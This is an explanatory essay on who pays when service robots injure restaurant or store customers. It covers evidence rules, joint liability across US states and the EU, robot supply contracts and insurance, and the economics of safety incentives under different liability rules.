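Customers have less access to evidence in Germany. A court can order a party to produce a document that either side has referred to, but it won't let a customer search the restaurant's files for something useful. Two judge-made rules help customers. If the customer cannot know what happened inside the business and the restaurant easily can, the restaurant must give a specific account, for example of the speed its staff had set. If an accident follows a typical pattern, the court may infer the usual cause unless the defendant proves facts that make another cause a serious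 possibility. This second rule is the nearest German equivalent of res ipsa, but a robot accident may be too new to have a typical pattern. Diners with a contract claim are better off, because once they prove a breach of duty, the restaurant must prove it was not at fault.

The best tactic for many customers will be to sue the maker and the restaurant together. If the new product liability rules apply to the robot, the court can order the maker to disclose its log, and can probably also consider the log when deciding the claim against the restaurant. Those rules don't cover a robot sold in 2024, so a diner in Cologne who is hit by one next spring will depend on the restaurant's footage, what its staff admit, and whatever records the maker chooses to hand over.

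## How the store, the maker and their insurers divide the bill

Accident law and the defendants' ability to pay determine which companies an injured customer can collect from. Who finally bears the loss often depends on documents the customer never sees, mainly the robot's supply contract and each company's insurance policies. For example, a restaurant may pay a burned child's family in full and then recover part of the money from the maker. If the family wins against the maker instead, the maker may demand reimbursement from the restaurant.

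### When one defendant cannot pay

If every defendant can pay, it hardly matters to the customer whether a state applies joint liability or separate shares. Suppose a jury values an adult diner's burns at $100,000 and finds the restaurant 70 percent responsible and the maker 30 percent, but the restaurant is bankrupt and uninsured. The amount the diner can collect then depends on the state. For California, assume that $40,000 of the award covers medical bills and lost wages and the rest covers pain.

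| Rule | Example | The maker pays | The diner goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability for everything | Massachusetts | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Joint liability for financial losses, separate shares for pain and suffering | California | $58,000 | $42,000 |
| Joint liability only for a defendant more than 50 percent responsible | Texas | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Separate shares | Arizona | $30,000 | $70,000 |

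If the maker had gone bankrupt instead, a Texas diner could collect the full $100,000 from the restaurant, because the restaurant's share is more than half, while an Arizona diner would get $70,000.

In American law, a defendant's claim to recover part of what it paid from another defendant is called contribution. Most states divide the loss by percentages of fault, but Massachusetts divides it equally between the defendants. The maker there could claim back only $50,000 even from a solvent restaurant, and a bankrupt one might pay a few cents on the dollar.

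Arizona juries can also assign a percentage of fault to someone the customer hasn't sued. Starship blames a third party in Trudy Perez's suit, and any fault the jury assigns to that party would reduce what she can collect from Starship. In *State Farm v. Premier Manufactured Systems* (2007), the state's supreme court ruled that defendants in strict product liability cases also owe only their own shares, so a shopper in Phoenix hit by a defective scrubber might have to collect separately from Tennant and Brain Corp. California holds the companies that supplied a defective product jointly liable, so a shopper there could collect the full amount from Tennant.

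Most claims settle, and the restaurant's insurer often makes the first offer. A diner who accepts $50,000 should check the release, because one that covers "all persons" may free the maker too. If the release names only the restaurant and the award is $100,000, some states subtract the $50,000 settlement, leaving $50,000 to collect from the maker, while others subtract the restaurant's 70 percent share, leaving $30,000.

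### Recourse under the EU directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), makes businesses in the supply chain jointly liable when more than one of them is liable (Article 12). Article 14 lets whichever business pays seek repayment from the others, and national law decides how they divide the sum.

Under a European Union exception for small software firms, a robot maker cannot make the supplier of defective software reimburse it if it waived that right by contract and the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. Such an enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most 10 million euros, counting partner and linked companies. The law's recitals justify this on the grounds that the robot maker is liable for the whole product anyway.

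The firm has to negotiate this waiver, and the waiver doesn't bind the diner, who can still sue the firm for the full sum. A careful firm would also ask the robot maker for an indemnity, a promise to bear the firm's losses. Larger suppliers can probably obtain the same waiver, because the Directive leaves recourse between businesses mostly to national law. A maker's lawyer could argue that this would make the exception for small firms pointless.

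A restaurant that has paid the customer cannot use Article 14, which covers only the supply chain. But Article 5 lets anyone who has taken over the injured person's rights bring the claim. Under section 426 of the German Civil Code, a joint debtor who pays the victim acquires the victim's claim to the extent that it is entitled to recourse. A Cologne restaurant, or its insurer, could argue that these rules let it sue the maker with the same advantages as the diner, including disclosure of the sensor log and the presumptions of defect. The argument seems sound, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

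Article 15 forbids any contract or national law that limits a maker's liability towards the injured person, but it does not stop businesses from shifting the cost between themselves afterwards.

### Signs and app terms

A sign saying that customers walk near a store's robots at their own risk, or a waiver in its ordering app, rarely defeats an injury claim. In England, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars traders from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability for negligent injury, and German law bars such exclusions in standard terms. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a waiver does not bar a personal injury claim against the seller of a new product.

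American courts are more tolerant of waivers of negligence claims, and often enforce them for gyms and ski slopes. A restaurant would struggle to show that a diner agreed to a waiver by walking past a sign, though the sign could still count as a warning. Many courts also refuse to let a parent waive a child's claim.

An arbitration clause in an app is a more realistic obstacle, because it leaves the claim alive but moves it from a jury to a private arbitrator. In 2024 Disney sought arbitration of a lawsuit over a fatal allergic reaction after a meal at a restaurant in its Florida resort. It relied partly on terms the victim's husband had accepted for its streaming service, and dropped the request after public criticism.

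### What the robot contracts provide

Businesses have much more freedom to divide losses between themselves. Bear Robotics' *Customer Agreement Terms & Conditions* (2026), which governs subscriptions to its tray robots, requires the restaurant to indemnify Bear against claims for bodily injury from the robot's use, including claims by the restaurant's own patrons. This duty does not apply to the extent that the injury resulted from the robot's failure to work materially as the agreement and Bear's documentation describe. Bear indemnifies the restaurant only against claims that Bear's products infringe someone's intellectual property.

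The exception doesn't cover every defect. A robot that drives into a child in plain view is presumably not working as documented, so Bear would keep that part of the loss. But a design can be legally defective even if the robot works exactly as documented. For example, if a jury held Bear liable for not enclosing the robot's trays, the contract on its face would pass the cost to the restaurant.

The restaurant must also indemnify Bear for losses connected with any failure to comply strictly with Bear's written instructions, with no exception for malfunctions. Few restaurants can follow every precaution in the manual, such as keeping chairs off the route, on every shift. Bear may also change the instructions during the subscription if it gives notice.

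California law governs the contract, and the restaurant's best reply comes from *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), which made commercial lessors strictly liable in California. Shell had leased out a fuel truck whose defective ladder injured an aircraft mechanic. The lessee had promised to indemnify Shell against claims connected with the truck, but the court refused to apply that promise to Shell's own strict liability because the clause did not clearly cover it. Bear's clause doesn't mention strict liability either. Bear could answer that because its clause excludes one kind of failure, it plainly covers the rest.

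Knightscope's *Machine-as-a-Service Subscription Agreement*, an undated contract for its security robots, is more balanced. Each side indemnifies the other for injuries that it or its staff directly cause. If a robot collided with a shopper in a mall, the two could still disagree about who caused it, since Knightscope owns and maintains the robot but the mall chose to have it patrol among shoppers.

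| | Bear Robotics | Knightscope |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity for a customer's injury | From the restaurant, unless the robot failed to work as documented | From each side, for injuries it directly causes |
| Cap on what the supplier owes the store | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Total fees under the contract, with no cap on the injury indemnity |
| Control of the legal defence | Bear, if it wishes, at the restaurant's expense | The side that owes the indemnity |
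| Store's main duties | Follow the instructions, prepare the site, carry insurance | Use the robot carefully, follow the instructions, keep it secure |
| Data | Bear owns all usage data, including images of patrons | The client owns video and audio, and Knightscope keeps the machine data |

Because Bear's cap counts only fees already paid, a restaurant whose robot hits someone in its second month might recover no more than a month or two of fees. Bear Robotics' *End User Licence Agreement* (2026), which covers the software, sets a different cap, the greater of 12 months' fees or $100,000, and removes it for death or injury caused by negligence. If the documents conflict, the licence prevails on the use of software and data, and the customer agreement on fees and other commercial terms. Neither rule clearly covers a dispute over a burned diner, so it would help the restaurant to describe the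 accident as a software failure. An arbitrator in San Francisco would decide the dispute confidentially, so other restaurants would probably never learn the result.

Both suppliers also keep the records that would show what the robot sensed. Bear's usage data includes error logs, routes, and lidar and camera data. Knightscope gives clients no access to its machine data and may delete their video after two weeks. A court can order a supplier to produce records it owns, but a restaurant trying to escape the indemnity by proving a malfunction still needs evidence from the company that benefits if the proof fails. A store with any bargaining power should insist on a clause requiring the supplier to preserve and share the log whenever a robot touches a person.

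Resellers may add their own terms. The *Terms and Conditions* of RobotLAB, an American robot reseller, require customers to indemnify the company against claims from misuse and against third-party claims related to the customer's operations, which could include almost any claim by a diner. A restaurant that gets a Bear robot through a reseller still contracts with Bear directly, so it might have to indemnify both Bear and the reseller for the same injury.

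The Chinese maker Pudu Robotics takes on more of the upkeep. Its *PUDU Care Packge (Standard) Service Terms for the U.S. Market* cover installation, maintenance and repair but include no indemnity for injuries, so ordinary rules on recourse apply unless another contract adds one. Pudu's engineers map the premises at the start and visit four times a year to calibrate the hardware and update the software. If a badly adjusted sensor caused a collision, the restaurant could blame that work, especially as Pudu accepts responsibility for its contractors' acts.

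### Bargaining power

Bear rejects conflicting terms in a restaurant's purchase order unless it has expressly agreed to them, and its resellers may not change the agreement. The owner of one restaurant can accept this or choose another supplier. A supermarket chain that orders hundreds of scrubbers can usually insist on its own terms, which typically require the supplier to indemnify the chain and add it to the supplier's insurance policy. The loss may therefore fall on the smaller company, even if the larger one could have prevented the accident more easily.

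Courts differ on whether to correct this. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a company had hired an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. The English Court of Appeal enforced the hirer's promise to indemnify the excavator's owner, because the clause only divided the cost between two businesses and did not affect the widow's compensation. German courts review standard terms even in contracts between businesses, and would probably strike down a clause that made a restaurant pay regardless of fault.

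### Which insurance policy responds

A store's commercial general liability policy normally pays first. The standard American form covers bodily injury caused by an accident, and the insurer also pays for the store's lawyers. Many policies also cover a small amount of medical bills, often $5,000 or $10,000, regardless of who was at fault. The usual motor vehicle exclusion shouldn't apply to a tray robot, because that exclusion is for vehicles designed for public roads. The insurer must still pay if the store goes bankrupt, so in the earlier example the diner would have received the restaurant's 70 percent share if the restaurant had been insured.

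General liability policies exclude liability that a store took on only by contract, but the standard form makes an exception where the store has agreed to bear another company's liability for injuring someone. That exception could cover a restaurant's promise to indemnify Bear. Some insurers limit it to injuries that the store at least partly caused, so the restaurant would have to pay the claim itself if the only fault lay in the robot's design. Bear's right to control the defence may also conflict with the insurer's, so a restaurant should show its insurer the contract before signing it.

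Suppliers have an interest in the store being insured. Bear requires the store to carry the kind of insurance that similar businesses carry, and can demand a certificate of insurance. No general law in the United States or the EU appears to require insurance for indoor service robots, though reformers have proposed one.

The maker's product liability policy covers claims that its robot was defective. Some policies sold outside North America exclude claims brought in the United States, so an American restaurant that rents a Chinese robot should ask for proof that the maker's policy covers U.S. claims.

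Ian Stewart, an American product liability litigator, warns in an article for CLM, an association for claims and litigation professionals, that product policies may not account for a machine that keeps learning after its sale, and that most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. He calls the result "silent AI" cover, meaning it is unsettled whether a policy includes injuries by robots. Stewart is writing about humanoids in private homes. The gap is smaller in a restaurant, where a general liability policy that covers accidental injury and doesn't mention AI should cover a collision with a robot. Cover is less certain if a hacker takes over a robot and drives it into someone. The cyber insurer will probably refuse to pay for the injury, so the store would need a general liability policy without a cyber exclusion.

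### The AI exclusions of 2026

Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly in their policies. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury and property damage. It defines generative AI as a machine learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses such as text, images or code.

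This exclusion probably doesn't apply to a collision with a tray robot, because the robot's person detector only classifies what the sensors pick up and creates no content. An insurer might call a braking command a "response", but courts read ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour. The exclusion is much more likely to apply to a humanoid greeter that uses a language model to turn a guest's request into movement. If the dance at the Cupertino restaurant was preprogrammed, as Haidilao said, an injury there would probably still have been covered.

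Other exclusions apply to any use of AI. The American insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a well-known one for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Those policies seldom pay for physical injuries, but the same wording in a restaurant's general liability policy could remove all cover for the robot. Owners should check the amendments at every renewal, when insurers are most likely to add them.

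Insurers will probably want more information from stores and restaurants, such as how many robots they run, whether the robots carry hot liquids, what training staff receive and whether anyone has reported a near miss. A business that answers falsely can lose its cover. Stewart expects closer scrutiny at renewal for companies that use AI, and advises makers and insurers to build up records of safety testing.

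After an accident, the store must notify its insurer promptly and cooperate with it. Standard American policies don't reimburse a store for payments it makes without the insurer's consent, except for first aid. A store that paid some of a child's medical bills, as the Chaozhou restaurant did, might have to bear that cost itself.

### Following the money in the Korean burn case

The parent in Pocheon is negotiating with the restaurant's insurer, according to The Korea Daily. Under South Korea's Commercial Act, an injured person can claim directly from a liability insurer up to the policy limit, which most American states do not allow before a judgment or settlement. *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어…"형사 고소 진행중"* (김다운, iNews24, 2026) reports that the hospital said the boy would need outpatient treatment for a year. A family that signs a full release this winter may find it hard to claim for later scar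 treatment.

Nobody has reported what contract the restaurant has with its robot supplier. Suppose the restaurant agreed to Bear's terms, has paid $12,000 in fees over the past year and carries insurance. A court applying joint liability sets damages for the burns at $80,000 and holds the restaurant 60 percent responsible and the maker 40 percent. The restaurant's insurer pays the family the full $80,000. If no contract governed how the restaurant and the maker split the bill, the insurer could recover the maker's 40 percent share, $32,000.

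If the maker is 40 percent at fault because of the open trays, the robot worked as documented and the indemnity applies. Claiming the maker's $32,000 share would then be pointless for the restaurant's insurer, because the restaurant would have to reimburse the maker. If the maker spent $50,000 on lawyers, the restaurant owes that too, and the accident costs the restaurant and its insurer $130,000 in total. The insurer pays all of this only if the policy covers the indemnity. If the court follows *Price* and reads the indemnity narrowly, the maker pays its $32,000 share and its own legal costs.

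If the maker's 40 percent share is based on the robot's failure to stop, the exception for malfunctions applies and the restaurant owes no indemnity. The insurer can then claim the $32,000 from the maker, but because it has only the restaurant's rights, the cap in the customer agreement would limit it to $12,000, leaving the restaurant's side to bear $68,000. The insurer would argue that the cap doesn't apply because its claim arises under accident law, not the agreement, or that the software licence's higher cap governs. Under Knightscope's terms, which don't cap the injury indemnity, the insurer could recover the full $32,000 if the arbitrator or court agreed that the maker had directly caused that part of the harm.

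The boy's family would receive $80,000 in each case. If the parent's criminal complaint led to a fine, ordinary liability insurance would not cover it, and the convicted party would have to pay it.

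## Whether the rules reward safer robots

Companies that expect to pay for injuries have a reason to prevent them. A restaurant might cover the soup its robot carries to avoid burns, and a maker might build a robot that detects children sooner. Current law gives stores a fairly strong reason to take cheap, visible precautions, but it gives makers a weaker reason to improve software, mainly because many injured customers never file claims and courts find software hard to judge.

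### The cheapest combination of care and harm

Economists start from the point that safety costs money too. A restaurant could prevent every robot burn by serving only cold food, but few diners would thank it. The aim is therefore to minimise the cost of precautions plus the harm that still happens. If *x* is the spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *L* the loss it causes, the sum to minimise is

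*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

It is at its lowest when one more dollar of precautions would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

Under Judge Hand's formula, a business is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than *PL*, the probability of an injury multiplied by the resulting loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, *P* has to mean the reduction in probability. A lid that halves the risk of a burn prevents half the expected loss, so a court that compared the lid's cost with the whole expected loss would demand too much precaution.

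In this example with invented figures, a tray robot causes $200 of expected harm a year if nobody takes precautions. Covered trays cost the store $30 a year and halve the risk. Better child detection costs the maker $40 a year per robot and halves whatever risk remains.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Covered trays | $30 | $100 | $130 |
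| Better detection | $40 | $100 | $140 |
| Both | $70 | $50 | $120 |

Using both precautions gives the lowest total. Covers still prevent $50 of harm for $30 if the robot already has better detection, and better detection prevents $50 for $40 if the trays already have covers. Another device that halved the risk again would prevent only $25 of the remaining $50 of harm, so it would be worth buying only if it cost less than $25.

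### Fault, strict liability and how much the robot runs

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two main liability rules in a 1980 article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. When only one party can prevent an accident, both rules lead that party to take the right level of care, provided that courts know what due care is and every victim collects in full. Under strict liability, the party pays for its precautions and for all the harm, so its cheapest choice is also the one with the lowest total cost to society. Under negligence, a party that takes due care pays only for that care, and the victim bears the remaining harm. Taking less care would cost the party more because it would be liable for the whole loss.

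The rules differ in their effect on the activity level, meaning how many robots a store uses and for how long. Suppose a careful restaurant could also run its robot on Sundays, when families fill the room. This would save it $10 a year and add $15 of expected harm. Under negligence the restaurant runs the robot because the diners bear the $15, but under strict liability it would have to pay for that harm itself, so it does not. A court could in theory find the Sunday use negligent, but courts seldom ask whether a defendant should have done something less often. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, restate Shavell's result more generally: only the party that bears the loss after everyone has taken due care has a reason to limit its activity.

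The Korean owner who kept robots out of a galbitang restaurant acted much as this result predicts. The owner evidently expected to pay for an accident no matter how careful the staff were.

### What each rule leads the store and the maker to do

Suppose the store is liable for negligence and nobody can sue the maker. The store covers its trays because the covers cost $30 and open trays would make it liable for $200 of harm. It then owes nothing for the $100 of harm that remains, so it has no reason to pay extra for better detection, and the maker has no reason to supply it. A court could change this by finding the store careless for renting a robot with poor detection, but the court would need to know what better detection costs and how much harm it prevents.

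If the maker pays for all the harm and the store pays for none, the maker adds detection, because spending $40 on it cuts the maker's payments for harm from $200 to $100. The store leaves its trays open. The maker could offer a discount to stores that cover their trays, but it would need some way to check that they do.

If the store is liable for harm caused by its carelessness and the maker for all other harm, both take precautions. The store covers its trays for the same reason as before, and the maker spends $40 improving the robot to save $50. An indemnity in the supply contract can remove the maker's incentive. If the store must reimburse the maker, the maker gains nothing by improving the robot unless stores can tell which robots are safer and will pay more for them.

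| Rule | The store | The maker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store negligence only | Covers the trays | Does nothing | $130 |
| Maker strict liability only | Leaves them open | Adds detection | $140 |
| Both | Covers the trays | Adds detection | $120 |
| Both, but one victim in five claims successfully | Covers the trays | Does nothing | $130 |

Actual product liability law is narrower than the strict rule in this table, since the maker pays only if the robot is defective. In theory the narrower rule can work equally well. If the court finds that better detection is worth its price, it will treat a robot without it as defective, and the maker will spend $40 to avoid paying $100. But the maker holds most of the evidence the court needs, and if it expects the court to miss the defect, it will not spend the $40.

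### When few victims claim

The last row of the table assumes that only one victim in five claims successfully. The maker then expects to pay $20 a year without better detection and $10 with it. Better detection costs $40 and saves the maker only $10, so it stops investing. The store still covers its trays, because open ones would cost it $40 in damages, but covering them now leaves it only $10 better off.

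In this example, the maker invests in detection only if at least four victims in five succeed in their claims, whereas the store gives up on covers only when fewer than 15 percent do. A careless store risks paying for all the harm, and using covers removes that liability entirely. The strictly liable maker pays for any harm that occurs whether or not it invests, so detection saves it only the cost of the harm prevented. If courts accurately applied a defect rule instead of full strict liability, investing would spare the maker $100 in liability, and it would keep investing as long as at least two victims in five succeeded.

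Fleet size also matters, because detection software costs about the same to develop for a hundred robots as for a hundred thousand. Software that costs $4 million and lasts ten years works out to $40 a year per robot for a fleet of 10,000 and $4 for a fleet of 100,000. The larger maker would invest even if only one victim in five won a claim. Small makers therefore lose the most incentive to invest when injuries don't lead to successful claims.

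Nobody appears to have measured what share of people hurt by robots file claims. A RAND Corporation survey published in 1991 found that only about one accidental injury in ten in the United States led to a liability claim, although many of those accidents were nobody else's fault. The share must be higher for serious burns. It is probably very low for bruised shins, because an American lawyer who takes a third of the award has little reason to take a $1,500 claim. In theory, courts could make up for the missing claims by multiplying damages by five when one victim in five succeeds. Some economists justify punitive damages this way, but American courts generally reserve them for outrageous conduct, and German courts do not award them.

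Public information also affects who sues. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the makers of some medical devices report problems in summary form and did not publish the reports, which numbered about 5.8 million. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that additional reports in the FDA's public database were associated with more lawsuits, while additional unpublished reports were not. Lawyers search the public database for cases. Robots have no equivalent database, so a lawyer whose client was scalded by a robot in Ohio may never hear that the same model scalded someone in Oregon.

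### Manufacturer residual liability

Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi, who work on the economics of law, propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability, which resembles the best rule in the table. If only the operator (here the store) was careless, the operator pays. If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective. If both were careless, a legal system can put the loss on either of them or divide it, and in the model the choice doesn't affect how they behave.

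The rule mainly targets what Guerra, Parisi and Pi call design limitations in the companion paper, *Liability for Robots I*. These are accidents in which a robot meets a situation nobody foresaw. Their example is a self-driving car whose software could not know that one stretch of road was unusually slippery. Under ordinary product liability, they argue, a court could not call that a design flaw, so the victim gets nothing and the maker has no reason to look for a fix. In a restaurant, the unforeseen situation might be a child crawling out from under a tablecloth.

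The formal model gives the total cost to society as

(*wz*/*r*)*pL* + *wx* + *zy* + *r*.

Here *w* is how much the store uses the robot, *z* is how much customers move around it, *x* and *y* are the care the store and customers take per unit of activity, and *r* is the maker's spending on research. The first term is the expected harm. Research spending has no multiplier in the last term because the maker pays for an algorithm once, however long the robots run. The total is lowest when *r* = √(*wzpL*), so a fourfold increase in use justifies twice the research. This result assumes that doubling research halves the harm, but the main conclusion, that a maker liable for the residual harm chooses the right amount of research, holds more generally.

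Guerra and colleagues claim several further benefits. A more dangerous robot has to sell at a higher price to cover the maker's expected liability, so buyers choose the safer one even if they know nothing about safety. Heavy users are the first to replace old robots, because a safer machine saves them the most effort. The maker also has a strong reason to install a recorder, since it escapes liability by proving that the store was careless. The company best able to gather the evidence would then do so, and customers would no longer have to reconstruct what the robot sensed.

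The model makes the demanding assumptions that a human operator has some control over the robot, that courts can tell whether the operator and the victim were careful, and that the market is perfectly competitive. It treats the maker as a single company, so it does not settle how Tennant and Brain Corp would split the damages. It covers only harm that results from the robot's decisions, so ordinary law applies if a scrubber's brakes fail. In the Korean burn case, the rule would cover the robot's failure to stop but not the use of an open bowl, which a waiter or a designer chose.

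One acknowledged weakness of the rule is that a careful store owes nothing, so it runs its robot too much. Guerra and colleagues answer that the maker can measure use and charge for it. Suppliers already collect the necessary data. In the invented example, spreading the remaining harm of $50 a year over 25,000 deliveries would add a fifth of a cent to each. But a flat fee per delivery is the same for soup on a crowded Sunday as for salad on a quiet Tuesday, even though the risks differ, and the supplier may not know which the robot is carrying. Customers pay the maker nothing, so they have no such fee to respond to.

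Old robots are another acknowledged problem, because the threat of liability does not influence a maker that has gone out of business. The proposal would instead treat the use of obsolete robots as negligence, or rely on inspections that can take them out of service.

In the model's solution everyone takes due care, so it misses a problem that careless stores cause. Suppose half the restaurants leave their trays open. Better detection costs $40 per robot and would prevent $100 of harm a year in each careless restaurant and $50 in each careful one, or $75 on average. But careless restaurants pay for their own accidents under this rule, so the maker saves $50 on only half its robots, or $25 on average, and does not invest. EU product liability law avoids this problem because the maker of a defective robot owes the victim full compensation even if the restaurant was also careless.

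Aviation is a precedent for dividing liability very differently. According to Guerra and colleagues, airlines have generally paid for accidents caused by autopilots, partly because the manufacturers wrote careful disclaimers and fought every claim, and partly because pilots must monitor the system and override it. Robot makers might like the same arrangement, but it fits restaurants poorly because pilots are trained for the task and sit at the controls, while waiters are usually away from the robot, carrying plates.

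No legal system has adopted manufacturer residual liability, so its effects are only predicted. Those effects also depend on victims being paid. If only one in five victims files a claim, the manufacturer invests too little in safety under this rule too.

### Weak makers, flat premiums and divided control

A maker also has no financial incentive to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. Suppose a safety feature would remove a 1 in 100 annual chance of a $5 million loss. The feature is worth $50,000 a year to society, but only $10,000 to an uninsured maker with $1 million in assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A single burn rarely bankrupts a company, but a software flaw shared by all its robots could injure many people within weeks.

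A foreign maker beyond the reach of American courts has a financial reason to prevent American injuries only if its distributor pays for them and can make it share the cost. The EU protects customers better by making importers liable, but the cost still reaches the maker only through the price and terms the importer can negotiate.

Insurance does not have to weaken the incentive to make robots safer. If a maker's premium fell by $50 per robot when it added better detection, it would still spend the $40 to add it. But insurers commonly base a restaurant's general liability premium on its sales, so a restaurant that covers its robots' trays pays the same as one with similar sales that does not, at least until one of them has a claim.

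Insurers cannot easily identify safer robots from accident counts alone. Suppose one tray robot in 1,000 causes a serious burn each year, and covered trays halve that rate. If half of South Korea's roughly 8,000 serving robots had covers, an insurer would expect two burns a year from the covered robots and four from the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Hard stops and light bumps are far more frequent, and suppliers' servers record many of them. An insurer with those records could base premiums on risk long before the burns showed a pattern. So far the makers have had little reason to share them.

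Control is also divided between the maker, which controls the software, and the store, which controls the floor. Each one's precautions can change the value of the other's. Suppose a new detection system removes 80 percent of the risk instead of half. Expected harm with open trays falls to $40, and covers would prevent only $20 of it, so the store can reasonably stop paying $30 for them. If the maker then sends out an update that makes the robot brake more gently, and expected harm climbs back to $200, the open trays are dangerous again and the store may not know. Likewise, the maker does not know that the store has moved two tables into the robot's path. A liability rule can penalize either of them afterwards, but neither can respond well to a danger it has not heard about, so a plain notice of what each update changes could be worth more than its small cost suggests.

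### Does the EU's rule on software updates help?

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive removes makers' defence for software defects that arise after the sale and are within their control, though it does not require them to update their robots. The 1985 rules already gave makers a reason to fix flaws present from the start, because they would have to pay for the injuries. The change matters for dangers that appear later, such as a harmful update or unsafe behaviour that the robot has learned.

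Suppose an update adds $60 a year of expected harm per robot, and correcting it costs $20. Under the old rules, the maker might owe nothing and leave the update in place. Under the new rules, it would expect to owe $60 if every victim claimed successfully, but only $12 if one in five did, which is less than the cost of the correction. The Directive's disclosure duty and presumptions could matter more than the lost defence, because if they raised the share of successful victims to one in two, the maker would expect to owe $30 and would correct the fault.

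A maker remains exposed to liability for as long as it can supply updates, so some makers may end support early or sell robots that cannot receive updates. Makers may also be tempted to release a robot too soon and repair it later. Galasso and Luo describe a theoretical model by Chen and Hua in which a firm can invest in safety before the sale or fix problems afterwards. In the model, as liability rises, investment before the sale first falls and then rises. Robot makers may be especially inclined to rely on later fixes because software fixes are cheap to distribute.

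On balance the rule is an improvement for new connected robots, though it gives the restaurant no additional reason to cover the soup.

### Has liability made other products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that product liability is worth its cost for many widely sold products. A company whose products hurt its customers loses sales, and regulators already require many precautions, so liability can add only what these two forces leave undone. They point to several studies from a period when American product litigation grew quickly:

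- The makers of small aircraft saw their liability costs rise from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate had been falling for decades, and it fell more slowly after liability increased.
- John Graham's statistical study of American car deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect of liability. In five case studies of particular hazards, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, liability was never necessary for the improvement, though it sometimes hastened one.
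- Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Their other main objection is expense. They report that for every dollar an injured person receives, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. In the invented example, full strict liability on top of store negligence makes the maker pay victims $50 a year per robot, so legal costs would add at least another $50. The better detection that results reduces the total cost of accidents by only $10. Small claims that an insurer settles by letter cost far less than contested ones, and the example doesn't include any benefit from compensating the injured. Still, the objection is serious for a rule that would make a maker pay for every accident.

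Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a few inconclusive studies cannot justify abolishing a body of law. Two earlier reviews of the same research had found the question open. They argue that aircraft and vaccines are poor tests, because the technology that keeps a plane in the air also keeps its passengers safe, and vaccine makers have few alternative designs. They cite interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms ranked liability above regulation and reputation as an influence on design, although the executives also found its signals vague. Lawsuits also uncover dangers that then reach newspapers and regulators, so they argue that removing liability would weaken the effects of regulation and reputation too. They also object on principle that, without liability, someone burned by a toaster would have no remedy even if she could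 prove that the manufacturer had been careless.

Both sides have a point, but the sceptical case is weakest for service robots. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability is easier to justify for products with small sales and for injuries to strangers, meaning people who are not the company's customers. In their example, a pizza parlour loses business if its food poisons diners, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. A diner scalded by a robot is closer to the pedestrian, because the robot maker's customer is the restaurant. The restaurant may lose customers and demand a better robot, but that pressure depends on other restaurants knowing which robot to avoid, and the reports from Pocheon did not identify it. Liability also has more to add where regulation is thin, as it is for restaurant robots in the United States. Regulation is stronger in the EU, so by this reasoning liability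 has somewhat less to add there.

### Does liability slow innovation?

The best evidence comes from medical devices. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what happened after Vitek, the leading American producer of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 following widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, the wealthy chemical company that had supplied the polymer. Other suppliers saw that they could be sued too, and a growing number stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

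The study compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where the trouble had started. The two groups had followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices. American firms fell behind foreign ones, which had easier access to foreign materials. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or producing an implant, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. The study estimates that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer faulty implants.

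The 2024 study followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major groups of lawsuits over one category of device lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the company being sued was roughly 40 percent less likely to introduce a new product in that category, and its competitors there slowed down about half as much. The effect did not spread to other categories, patenting did not fall, and new products returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the litigation ended. Galasso and Luo also found that a smaller share of the problems reported with later devices involved deaths or injuries, and that companies were more likely to file safety-related patents during the lawsuits. The injury data are only suggestive because they don't account for how many people used each device.

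Earlier work also suggests that liability does not generally discourage innovation. In the 1980s, large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, according to a study by Viscusi and Moore. When some states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, medical device patenting there declined, apparently because doctors had less use for technology that prevents injuries.

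Liability therefore seems to harm innovation most when it falls on a company that earns little from the product and cannot control its safety. Galasso and Luo say this could happen in robotics, because start-ups are important there and the risks are hard to predict. If a small robot maker went bankrupt after a series of burns, the injured customers' lawyers would next consider suing the makers of its lidar or steering software. A lidar company that sells mostly to car makers might then decide that restaurant robots are not worth the risk. The component defences in American and EU law reduce this danger, but a supplier still has to pay lawyers to establish them. The danger is probably smaller for robots than for implants, because customers' injuries so far have been few and mostly minor.

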